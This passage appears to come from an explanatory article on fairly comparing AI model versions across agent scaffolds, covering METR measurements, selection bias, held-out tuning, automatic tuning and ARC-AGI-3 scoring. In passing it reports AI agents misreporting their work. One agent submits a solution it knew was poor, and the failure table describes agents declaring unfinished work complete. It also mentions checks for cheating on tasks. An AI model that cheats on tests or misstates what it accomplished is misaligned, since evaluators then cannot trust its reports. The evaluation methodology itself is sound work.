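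The tester could count past work and give B eight weeks. That is fair if the tester knows how much work went into A's scaffold, but outsiders don't know this for a commercial product, or how much of that work affected benchmark scores. Alternatively, the tester could start both models from the same untuned scaffold and spend two weeks on each. Both then score 60% and the comparison is correct, but the tester has discarded a scaffold with which A scored close to 70%, so the result is a poor estimate of what either model can do. The two aims of option two, a high lower bound and a fair difference, conflict here.

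The tester could also start B from A's mature scaffold. This often gives B part of the benefit. For example, the scaffold that Park and colleagues tuned on Claude Opus 4.6 also helped Haiku 4.5. However, the scaffold will also contain workarounds made for A.

METR's published time horizons show how uneven the effort can be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the other models used the same scaffolding "with at most minor changes", and most of them ran in a basic scaffold called Modular. o1 and its preview version seemed to struggle with using tools and acting as agents, so METR gave them their own scaffolds.

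Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound and say that some models may be somewhat more capable than measured. A few weeks of extra tuning on two models makes little difference to the paper's main subject, a six-year trend in which horizons grew from under a minute to about 50 minutes. It could matter when comparing two particular models. o1's horizon was 39 minutes and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 29, and readers can't tell from the paper how much of that gap came from the extra work on o1. The trend would also look too steep if testers put steadily more effort into newer models.

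### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, a researcher at METR tested the common assumption that a developer's own product is the best scaffold for its models. The researcher compared two models' time horizons in METR's general scaffolds with those in the developers' native scaffolds.

METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple single-agent loop, and GPT-5 in Triframe. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for advice on strategy, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the top-rated action. The researcher then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

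The native scaffolds needed small changes to run in METR's software. The researcher added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left, and retries for requests that timed out. On one of the 69 task families in HCAST, METR's main task collection, both agents ran without the token messages because of a scoring issue. After the runs, the researcher looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's scaffolds and read those transcripts for technical faults. In some runs, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs. The researcher also checked for cheating, first with a language model that scanned every run and then by hand.

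| Model | Native scaffold | METR's scaffold | Bootstrap samples in which the native scaffold won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

A bootstrap sample is a random redraw of the test results, with repeats allowed, from which the researcher recalculates both horizons. For Opus 4.5, each scaffold had the longer horizon in about half of the samples. For GPT-5, Triframe had the longer horizon in most samples, but the difference is not statistically significant.

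The check for faults could only help the native scaffolds, because it began with the tasks on which they had done badly, yet they still showed no advantage. But a difference that isn't significant may still be real, and these percentages don't show how large a difference the test could have missed. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models, and probably doesn't for other recent ones. Earlier checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement from native scaffolds.

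The researcher considered several ways in which the test might have undersold Claude Code and Codex:

- The token budget was 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, whichever scaffold they ran in, and the native scaffolds may need more. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code were still rising near the limit, so the researcher repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary horizon barely changed. GPT-5 in Codex had no such rerun.
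- OpenAI also offers GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, which might do much better there. The researcher thought this plausible but doubted that it would more than double the horizon.
- The adapted scaffolds were still "rough around the edges". Prompting the agents not to give up early might have improved their results moderately. There were also some timeouts, which the researcher expected to matter little.

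The transcripts suggest why a polished product might not help in this kind of test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, although no user was there to answer. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and step in when something goes wrong, while METR's agents work alone. A developer's native scaffold may therefore well be the best one for its customers but only average on an unattended benchmark.

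METR also made preliminary measurements of the two remaining pairings, and Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. So METR compared each model's native scaffold with the better of METR's two for that model. If METR had run both models in ReAct alone, GPT-5 would probably have looked weaker than it did in Triframe, although METR doesn't report how large these differences were.

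Testers have to try scaffolds on each model, because a model's family is a poor guide to which scaffold suits it. METR first built Triframe, which has several roles, for OpenAI's o1-preview, but the researcher regards it as suited to reasoning models in general. Starace found that another multi-role scaffold clearly helped Claude models and did little for GPT-5.5. That scaffold only loosely resembles Triframe, so the finding doesn't strictly conflict with the Triframe result, but it is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's models do better in scaffolds with several roles.

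The best scaffold also depends on the tasks. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, a study of automatic tuning by Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 73% in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 99 questions about office documents. On 66 research questions, it scored 70% in mini-SWE-agent and 43% in OpenCode. A scaffold chosen on one benchmark may therefore be a bad choice for another, even with the same model.

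### The luck of the best score

Choosing the highest of several scores also picks out good luck. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 60%, one score has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

Suppose a tester tries *k* scaffolds that are all equally good, so that every one has a true rate of 60%. The highest score will still be above 60%, on average by about

*e*(*k*) × 4.9 × √(1 − ρ) points.

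Here *e*(*k*) is the average of the highest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten. ρ is the correlation between the random errors in the scaffolds' scores. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

| Scaffolds tried | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
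| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 9.1 points | 4.6 points |

If a team tries two scaffolds on the old model and ten on an equally good new one, the new model will appear to lead by nearly 5 points (7.5 − 2.8). If the team has instead tried ten scaffolds on the old model over the years and only two on the new one, the same error will understate the new model's improvement by nearly 5 points.

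These figures assume independent errors, as if each scaffold were tested on its own 100 tasks. In practice all the scaffolds run on the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score. This doesn't help one scaffold beat another, so the bias shrinks. If every scaffold solves the same 60 tasks, all the scores are equal and picking the best creates no bias. At the other extreme, each scaffold has an independent 60% chance of solving each task, and sharing the tasks doesn't reduce the bias. Real agents fall between these extremes. If the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.75, the false gain in the example drops from nearly 5 points to 2.4, which is still as large as many reported differences between models.

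Running each scaffold several times also reduces the bias, because it averages out the luck of individual runs.

### Choosing on some tasks and scoring on others

Held-out tasks remove this bias. The tester picks the scaffold that scores best for each model on development tasks, freezes it, and runs it on tasks not used to choose it. Good luck on the development tasks doesn't carry over to the new ones, so in the example both models score 60% on average, whether the tester tried two scaffolds or ten. The tester has to publish the held-out score, because the development score still includes that luck.

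Choosing the scaffold on separate tasks leaves fewer for the test. If a benchmark has 300 tasks and the tester uses 100 for choosing, the standard error on the other 200 is 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 on all 300. The tester also has to avoid adjusting the scaffold after a disappointing held-out score and testing again, because that turns the held-out tasks into development tasks.

Held-out tasks don't correct for unequal tuning effort. Suppose the scaffolds' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the tester tries ten scaffolds on one model and two on the other. If the tester can identify the best scaffold for each model, the best of ten will truly be about 3 points better than the best of two, on average. The held-out scores will rightly include that difference, but a reader could mistake it for a difference between the models. The tester therefore needs equal tuning budgets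 as well as held-out tasks. If all the tasks come from one benchmark, a scaffold can also fit that benchmark's general style, which a second benchmark would help to expose.

METR now works roughly this way. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses a small development set to choose a scaffold for each model, from options including ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and makes small changes to remove spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. The evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

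Under METR's 2024 guidelines, a development score well above the test score suggests overfitting, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets of tasks. Evaluators who suspect overfitting should ideally also run a version of the agent less closely fitted to the development tasks, to see whether the tuning has lowered the test score.

Under those guidelines, evaluators may fix spurious failures that first appear on the test set, or count those runs as successes. This makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, but it also lets evaluators raise scores after seeing them. In a comparison, a team that reads B's failures more patiently than A's will give B more points. The same people should therefore review both models' failures by the same rules, preferably without knowing which model produced which run.

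### Letting another model do the tuning

Automatic scaffold tuning looks like a good way to standardise effort across models. A program starts from the same scaffold for every model, has a fixed budget, and doesn't lose interest in tuning the older model as a person might. Researchers already use rules like these to compare tuning methods. *HarnessFlow* (2026) fixes the starting scaffold, the coding agent that makes the edits, the number of candidates and the test procedure, and runs every method five times.

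Ursekar and colleagues at Scale AI built the most thorough protocol of this kind. An optimiser (a language model in a coding scaffold) tries to improve a simple agent. The protocol divides each task set into three parts. The optimiser sees every result and transcript on the development tasks (20%), but only the overall score on the validation tasks (40%). It has no access to the test tasks (40%), which the evaluation server runs only after the optimiser has submitted its final scaffold. The optimiser may run the agent over the development and validation tasks up to four times each, within a token limit. The software enforces these restrictions, so fairness doesn't depend on the optimiser following instructions.

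The study covers five optimiser models on four task sets, with 111 scored runs. It reports gains as a share of the distance between the starting score and 100%. The table below converts the highest average gain on each task set into an ordinary score and compares it with the scores of existing scaffolds that nobody had tuned for the study.

| Task set and model under test | Starting scaffold | Best automatic tuning | Best existing scaffold |
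|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34% | about 76% | 73% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46% | about 72% | 70% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench, Grok Build | 24% | about 46% | 61% (OpenCode) |
| GAIA, gpt-5.4-mini | 0% | about 49% | 51% (OpenHands) |

Automatic tuning greatly improved the weak starting scaffolds, but at best it roughly matched existing software, and on Terminal-Bench it fell 15 points short. (Both right-hand columns show the best of several results, so the scores are slightly inflated.) A tester who relied on automatic tuning alone would report 46% as the best known result for Grok Build, although a free scaffold reaches 61%. Existing scaffolds therefore belong among the candidates for every model.

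Equal budgets didn't produce equal results, either. On OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 as optimiser raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash to about 76%, while GPT-5.6-terra, using the same coding scaffold and rules, raised it only to about 43%. Results also varied between runs of the same optimiser. Kimi K3's two runs in OpenCode captured 23% and 59% of the possible gain, for final scores of about 49% and 73%. If a tester had used one run for model A and the other for model B, two identical models would have appeared 24 points apart. That spread is unusually wide, but it is a strong reason to run several independent searches for each model, which *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* also recommends over spending the same budget on one long search.

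The budget limits need checking as well. The median optimiser used only 4% of its allowed evaluation requests but 82% of its allowed task runs, so equalising the number of requests would not have equalised effort. Ursekar and colleagues recorded the optimiser's reasoning but did not limit it. A tester who wants equal effort would have to cap that too.

In most runs, the submitted scaffold's test score was lower than the best validation score reached during optimisation. The best-of-*k* calculation predicts this pattern, though Ursekar and colleagues point out that the validation tasks may simply have been easier.

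HarnessOpt-Bench compares optimisers using a single model under test for each task set, so it doesn't show whether one optimiser tunes equally well for two different models. A Claude optimiser may be better at finding what helps a Claude agent than what helps a Gemini one, and nobody has ruled this out. Letting each model tune its own scaffold wouldn't solve the problem, because the score would mix skill at the tasks with skill at building scaffolds. A tester can instead use each of two optimisers from different developers on both models and check whether the gap between the models' scores stays the same.

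Optimisers also improve quickly. Across five successive GPT releases used as the optimiser, the gain on OfficeQA rose from 3% to 49% of the maximum possible, with the model under test and the budget unchanged. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have scored about 36% with the scaffold from the first release and 66% with the one from the last. If a team tuned model A with last year's optimiser and tunes model B with this year's, the optimiser's progress will look like progress from A to B. The team has to retune A with the current optimiser before comparing the two.

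## Option three: reporting both results

The third option is to run both comparisons and publish the results side by side. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, adopted a version of this for its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 after a dispute with OpenAI about the official scaffold.

### OpenAI's objection to the official scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based 2D games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. Anyone can play 25 of the games, but official scores come from a separate "Semi-Private" set that ARC Prize does not publish.

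OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Semi-Private set in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

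OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of the cut-off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives no score for either setting alone, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

OpenAI's main argument is that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so the official scaffold tested Sol under conditions most of its users never encounter. This is a good argument, but OpenAI had an interest in making it. Five days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken the record with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI also recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests that use OpenAI's settings. Such tests would show realistically how its own products perform, but they would let one competitor set the conditions for a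 comparison between companies.

ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardised approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, which would make deciding what to write down part of the test.

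The weak point in ARC Prize's position is the comparison with people. Its policy is to test humans and AI systems the same way, but human players remember what they were thinking one move ago. The Decoder also describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If it did, the same rules may have left the two companies' models with different amounts of memory.

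### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features designed by the model's provider, which for Astra means keeping the hidden reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these Semi-Private scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort (the last column is a subtraction):

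| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness and about 3 on the Provider Adapter. One likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to interpret the game again on every turn, so how much it can think each time matters more. OpenAI found that Sol thought for less time before each action once it could see its past reasoning. The score at "low" effort doesn't fit this explanation, because it is lower than the score with no reasoning at all. That may be chance, since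 ARC Prize runs each setting only once.

The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning explains only part of the Provider Adapter's gains. If Astra produces no hidden reasoning at that setting, there is none to retain, yet the adapter still adds 61.5 points. The fuller record of the game probably accounts for most of that gain.

Scores this close to 100% can barely rise with more effort. The Provider Adapter result shows that Astra can master these games, but it can't distinguish Astra from a better model.

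ARC Prize regards the two scaffolds as answering different questions and said it would report both results from then on, clearly labelled. Its *Official Testing Policy* is slightly weaker, saying only that the foundation "may report" results under the two conditions. The Provider Adapter switches on features that OpenAI already offers to any developer. Nobody searched for the scaffold that suits Astra best, so the adapter is not quite a per-model best scaffold. This hardly matters with Astra at 99.9%, but a proper search might find a much better scaffold for a weaker model.

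### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

After the launch, many readers saw Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, though the two figures come from different scaffolds. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a large like-for-like improvement of 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points in the headline comparison came from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter. The improvement on the Provider Adapter itself is unknown because ARC Prize has not published a score for Sol on it. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used instead because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the Semi-Private ones.

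Effort settings can cause a smaller version of the same error. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort. Astra leads it by 32.5 points with Astra at max effort, and by 24.6 with both at high effort.

Even results labeled "Standard" need a version number. Around the start of June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* linked to a revised default system prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry context forward. Because this scaffold tests in large part how well a model keeps notes, scores from before and after that change may not be comparable.

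### Other models since September

More pairs of scores appeared by the end of the year. The Standard scores for the three newest models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's December results. The Provider Adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 is an inference. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model at 97.7%, and Faisal reports a Standard score of 81.2%, so 97.7% must be the Provider Adapter score.

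| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The four newest models' scores span 31 points on the Standard harness and less than 3 on the Provider Adapter. Fable 5.2 leads on Standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the Provider Adapter.

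ARC Prize's results page puts all ARC-AGI-3 scores in one column, which appears to mix the two conditions. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, Opus 5 at 30.16% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. It also lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, which is better than GPT-6.2 Astra if that is a Standard score but far behind if it is a Provider Adapter score. Anyone who copies the number without its condition leaves out the information needed to interpret it.

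Opus 5 has no official Provider Adapter score, but other developers have published high scores for it in their own scaffolds. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level in the company's open-source scaffold, and compares this with the official score of 30.16%. The developers mention no verification by ARC Prize, but they have published their code, so others can check the claim. They describe 25 games, the same number as in the public set, whereas the official score comes from the hidden games. Their scaffold also let Opus 5 search a complete log of the game and write programs, 734 in all. The result suggests that Opus 5 can do far better with code and a searchable history, but it doesn't belong in either column of the table.

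### Launch tables that mix scaffolds

Companies often make the same kind of comparison when they release a model. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) examined the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in the first days of September. Many of the rivals' scores came from public leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements, although the tables looked like head-to-head tests. Google took one Opus 5 score directly from Anthropic's launch post, and OpenAI repeated a whole row of Anthropic's figures.

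Marie doesn't object to reusing a published score if the source is clear and the test conditions really match. The problem is that a company may give its new model a fresh run with a carefully chosen setup, and then compare the result with an older or lower-effort score for a competitor. This tends to favour the new model. The same models can get very different scores under one benchmark's name:

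| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 leads Sol on AutomationBench in both tables, by 7.3 and 3.6 points. A reader who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would find Sol almost 20 points ahead. The tables don't show how much of the difference between them comes from the scaffold, and the benchmark version, limits or scoring may also have differed.

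Conditions can differ even on a shared leaderboard. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on *Agents' Last Exam*. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had removed nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The effort settings also differed. Nine tasks are 7% of the benchmark, so removing them could have raised or lowered the lead by a good part of its 5.5 points.

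### How to read the two differences

Write Δ(R) for the new model's gain over the old one in the reference scaffold, and Δ(best) for its gain when each model has its best scaffold. The two are related by

Δ(best) − Δ(R) = [L(B) − S(B, R)] − [L(A) − S(A, R)],

where L is a model's score in its best scaffold. Each bracket is the benefit that one model gets from a scaffold chosen for it. In the invented update, B gets 14 points and A gets 10, so Δ(best) is 4 points larger than Δ(R). If the two differences are far apart, one model needs the special scaffold much more than the other, or the tester found a better one for it.

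In the four cases below, a score "rises" only if the increase is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

If both scores rise, that is the best evidence this design can give that the new model is more capable, at least on these tasks. Some users may still not benefit, since a company that keeps the old model's scaffold can lose points, as in the invented update. For that company, the useful extra run would test the new model in whatever scaffold it plans to use. A researcher interested only in capability would learn more from a second, different kind of reference scaffold or a second benchmark.

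Sometimes only the fixed-scaffold score rises. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the Standard score went up by 7.6 points and the Provider Adapter score by about 0.1. The new model does more without help, but the old one could already reach the same level with it. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The benchmark has run out of room, as it has here. Harder tasks would settle this, or a finer measure on the same tasks. ARC Prize, for example, counts actions, and found that Astra at max effort needed about half as many per level as the human baseline. Two models that both score close to 100% may still differ in that count.
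- The old model's scaffold was already supplying what the new model has now learned to do, like Anthropic's context resets. The tester can remove that part and run both models again. If only the old model gets worse, this explanation is probably right.
- The new model's scaffold needs more work. Another round of tuning, scored on held-out tasks, will show whether its best score is still climbing.

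If the second explanation is right, a company with a good scaffold may not get a higher score from the update, though it might be able to make its product simpler and cheaper.

The DeepSeek-V4-Flash update described earlier showed the opposite pattern, a rise only in the best-scaffold score. The new version did no better than the old one in mini-SWE-agent, but the score rose by 11 points when each version used the best of three scaffolds. A result like this supports the claim that the new model can do more in a suitable scaffold, but not that it is better in general. Anyone who uses it in a scaffold like the reference one should expect little improvement.

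A tester should be more suspicious of this pattern, because extra tuning or a lucky choice of scaffold can also produce it. The most useful next step is to run the old model in the new model's best scaffold. If the old model also improves there, its best score rises and the new model's apparent gain shrinks or disappears. Otherwise, the gain depends on the new model. The tester can then try a second reference scaffold to find out whether the first was a bad fit for the new model.

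When the two differences have opposite signs, no single statement about which model is better is correct. A tester who uses the old product's scaffold as the reference would see the new model score lower than the old one in that scaffold, but higher when each model runs in its best scaffold. In the invented update, the differences are −6 and +10. Running both models in a scaffold that nobody tuned on either would show whether the loss came from co-tuning. If the new model instead scores higher in the fixed scaffold and lower when each model runs in its best one, the reason may be that the old model's scaffold has had years of work and the new model's only two weeks. The next step is then more tuning for the new model.

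Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are rivals, not two versions of one model, and their order seems to reverse between harnesses. Fable leads by 10.9 points on the Standard harness and trails by 2.3 on the Provider Adapter. It is safer to treat the Provider Adapter result as a tie near the maximum, because the Semi-Private set had 55 games in June, so 2.3 points is little more than one game, and ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs. Repeating both Provider Adapter runs would show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is really ahead there.

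### Selective quotation

One objection to publishing two numbers is that people will quote whichever they like, and some have. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an article about how much the harness matters, lists Astra's 99.9% among striking results without naming the harness behind it.

Publishing only the Standard score wouldn't have prevented this, because OpenAI would still have had its own figure. It produced one for Sol in July without ARC Prize's help. By publishing both scores on launch day, ARC Prize gave journalists what they needed to correct the claim, and some got it right immediately. In the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) puts the Standard score first and explains where the higher one came from.

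Labels alone are weak protection because people can easily drop them when copying a number. It would help more if testers published the change between models within each condition, such as "+54.9 points, Standard", so that the easiest figure to quote is already a fair comparison. They could also mark missing runs. Readers had no score for Sol on the Provider Adapter, and many used 7.8% in its place. ARC Prize already promises to explain why it omits a reasoning level, and it could do the same for an omitted scaffold.

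As with several reference scaffolds, the tester should choose the headline result before seeing any scores, based on the decision at hand.

### What the second result costs

Two scaffolds don't necessarily double the bill. At the prices in ARC Prize's table, the six Standard runs of Astra cost about $240,000 and the six Provider Adapter runs about $118,000. The second scaffold therefore added roughly half to the cost. Testing six effort levels was far more expensive than testing two scaffolds. A single effort level, max, would have cost $43,430 for both. (Every one of the twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a run, so the foundation must have made an exception or changed how it applies the limit.)

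These figures exclude tuning, which cost little here because the Provider Adapter relies on existing features. A real search for each model's best scaffold can cost much more than the final test. A team with a small budget can limit the search to a few existing scaffolds, or run the best-scaffold comparison on a random third of the tasks. Using a third of the tasks makes that result about 1.7 times as uncertain, which is acceptable for checking only whether the two differences roughly agree.

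Running the second comparison only when the first one is disappointing saves money, but it gives a new model two chances to look better and never puts a good result through the same test. If the team wants to run the comparisons in stages, it should decide beforehand which results will trigger the second one, and include some good results among them.

### A minimal reporting table

The table below combines the scores from the invented update with invented test conditions. It includes the two main comparisons, the crossed runs that help explain them, and the details needed to interpret the scores.

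| | Old model A | New model B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scaffold (R, version 1.2) | 50% | 56% | +6 points, with its uncertainty range |
| Best scaffold found | 60% (a) | 70% (b) | +10 points, with its uncertainty range |
| In the other model's best scaffold | 52% (b) | 54% (a) | None: the scaffolds differ |
| Reasoning effort | High | High | Same |
| Limits per task | 2 million tokens, 1 hour | 2 million tokens, 1 hour | Same |
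| Tasks and runs | 200 held-out tasks, 3 runs | 200 held-out tasks, 3 runs | Same |
| Tuning | 6 scaffolds, 40 hours, plus earlier product work | 6 scaffolds, 40 hours | A had a head start |
| Excluded tasks | 0 | 2, provider errors | Compare on the 198 shared tasks |
| Cost of the test runs | $3,000 | $3,600 | +20% |

A team that can't do the crossed runs should write "not run" in those cells. If it can do only one, it should test B on scaffold a, because that is the agent its customers will get if the company changes only the model. Scores from another organisation belong in the table only if their source and date are given and the scaffold version, effort and limits match. Otherwise they should go in a separate list, and the team shouldn't calculate any change from them.

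## Running the comparison and ruling out scaffold faults

Even a complete set of scores can be wrong because a grader rejected correct answers, a token limit cut runs short, or a 6-point gain was luck. The procedure below guards against all three. It uses the invented models A and B again, with scaffold a (tuned on A), scaffold b (tuned on B) and the reference scaffold R.

1. Fix the question and the smallest difference that would change the decision.
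2. Freeze every version, and record which models' runs the engineers used to tune each scaffold.
3. Run A and B on a, R and b. This makes six combinations, or cells.
4. Read transcripts from every cell.
5. Correct faults by a rule written before the first run.
6. Rerun every cell that a correction affects.
7. Calculate B's gain on each scaffold, with its uncertainty.
8. Report the gains, the faults, and the scores before and after the corrections.

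### Before the first run

The smallest difference that matters depends on the decision. If B costs 20% more to run, a company might want it to score at least 3 points higher before switching. Writing this threshold down before the test stops the team from counting a 2-point gain as progress but dismissing a 2-point loss as noise. The threshold also determines how many tasks the test needs.

Freezing versions means saving the model identifier, the scaffold's code, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the reasoning effort, the limits, the tasks and the grader. A model's name alone may not be enough, because a provider can point the same name at an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour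 in long conversations had reversed.

Starace used dated model identifiers where providers offered them, but Google's preview model had none. When a model has no dated identifier, testers can run all the cells within a few days and repeat some of the early tasks at the end to check whether the results have changed.

Comparing A with itself is also a useful pilot. Testers run A twice in the same scaffold and analyse the second set of runs as if it came from a new model. If A appears to beat itself by 5 points, a 5-point gain for B is little evidence that B is better. METR also recommends putting a well-known model through the whole procedure to check whether its score is about what one would expect.

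### Which cells to keep

Six cells may cost too much. The best three or four depend on the question:

| Question | Three cells | Fourth cell |
|---|---|---|
| Is B better under the same conditions? | A on R, B on R, B on b | A on a |
| How well can each model perform? | A on a, B on b, A on b | B on a |
| Should the company upgrade? | A on a, B on a, B on b | A on b |

For the same-conditions question, the two runs on R give the answer, and B on b shows whether R is holding the new model back. (Nobody should subtract A's score on R from B's score on b, which is how the misleading 20-point gain arose.)

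A company needs to run its current product, the same product with B swapped in, and the retuned product. The fourth run, A on b, shows whether the company could have gotten the improvement without changing the model. In the invented example it couldn't, because A's score drops from 60% to 52% on b.

Another way to save money is to keep all the scaffolds and use fewer tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks to find out when this works. Its reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a ranking reflects lasting differences. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed model–scaffold pairs, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

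This is because adding tasks averages out only the luck of which tasks a benchmark contains. Averaging out the model–scaffold interaction requires more scaffolds, and the benchmarks they examined in most detail had only two or three each. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the models' coefficient by less than 0.1.

A team that can do 1,200 runs per model will usually learn more about the models from 400 tasks on three scaffolds than from 1,200 tasks on one. But if the team has only 100 tasks, splitting them across scaffolds would make the results for each model and scaffold too noisy to interpret. Hardy and colleagues also studied rankings of many models, but two versions of one model may interact with scaffolds less.

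### Telling a scaffold fault from a weaker model

METR's guidelines sort failures into three groups. A spurious failure, such as a software bug, has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. A tradeoff falls between the two, because a fix that helps on some tasks could do harm on others. One of METR's examples is an agent that checks every step until it runs out of tokens.

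Tradeoffs are awkward to handle because they account for much of why a scaffold fits one model better than another. A workable rule is to leave them alone in R and deal with them only while tuning a and b on development tasks.

The same symptom can come from the scaffold or from the model:

| Symptom | Suggests a scaffold fault | Suggests a weaker model | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected tool calls | The content is right but the format is wrong, in the same way on many tasks | The format is right but the command is useless | Carry out the intended action and continue from there |
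| Empty outputs | The provider returned an error, or reasoning used up the whole token cap | The model finished normally with room to spare | Look up the finish reason and token count |
| Truncation | Text stops mid-sentence at a limit, or the prompt has lost earlier material | The model had the material in view and ignored it | Compare what the model received with the full history |
| Early stopping | The scaffold took a progress note for a final answer, or time ran out on a slow server | The model declared unfinished work complete | Let both models continue on the same tasks |
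| Correct answers marked wrong | The grader objects to a space, a unit or an equivalent number | The answer is wrong in any format | Have someone regrade it without seeing the model's name |

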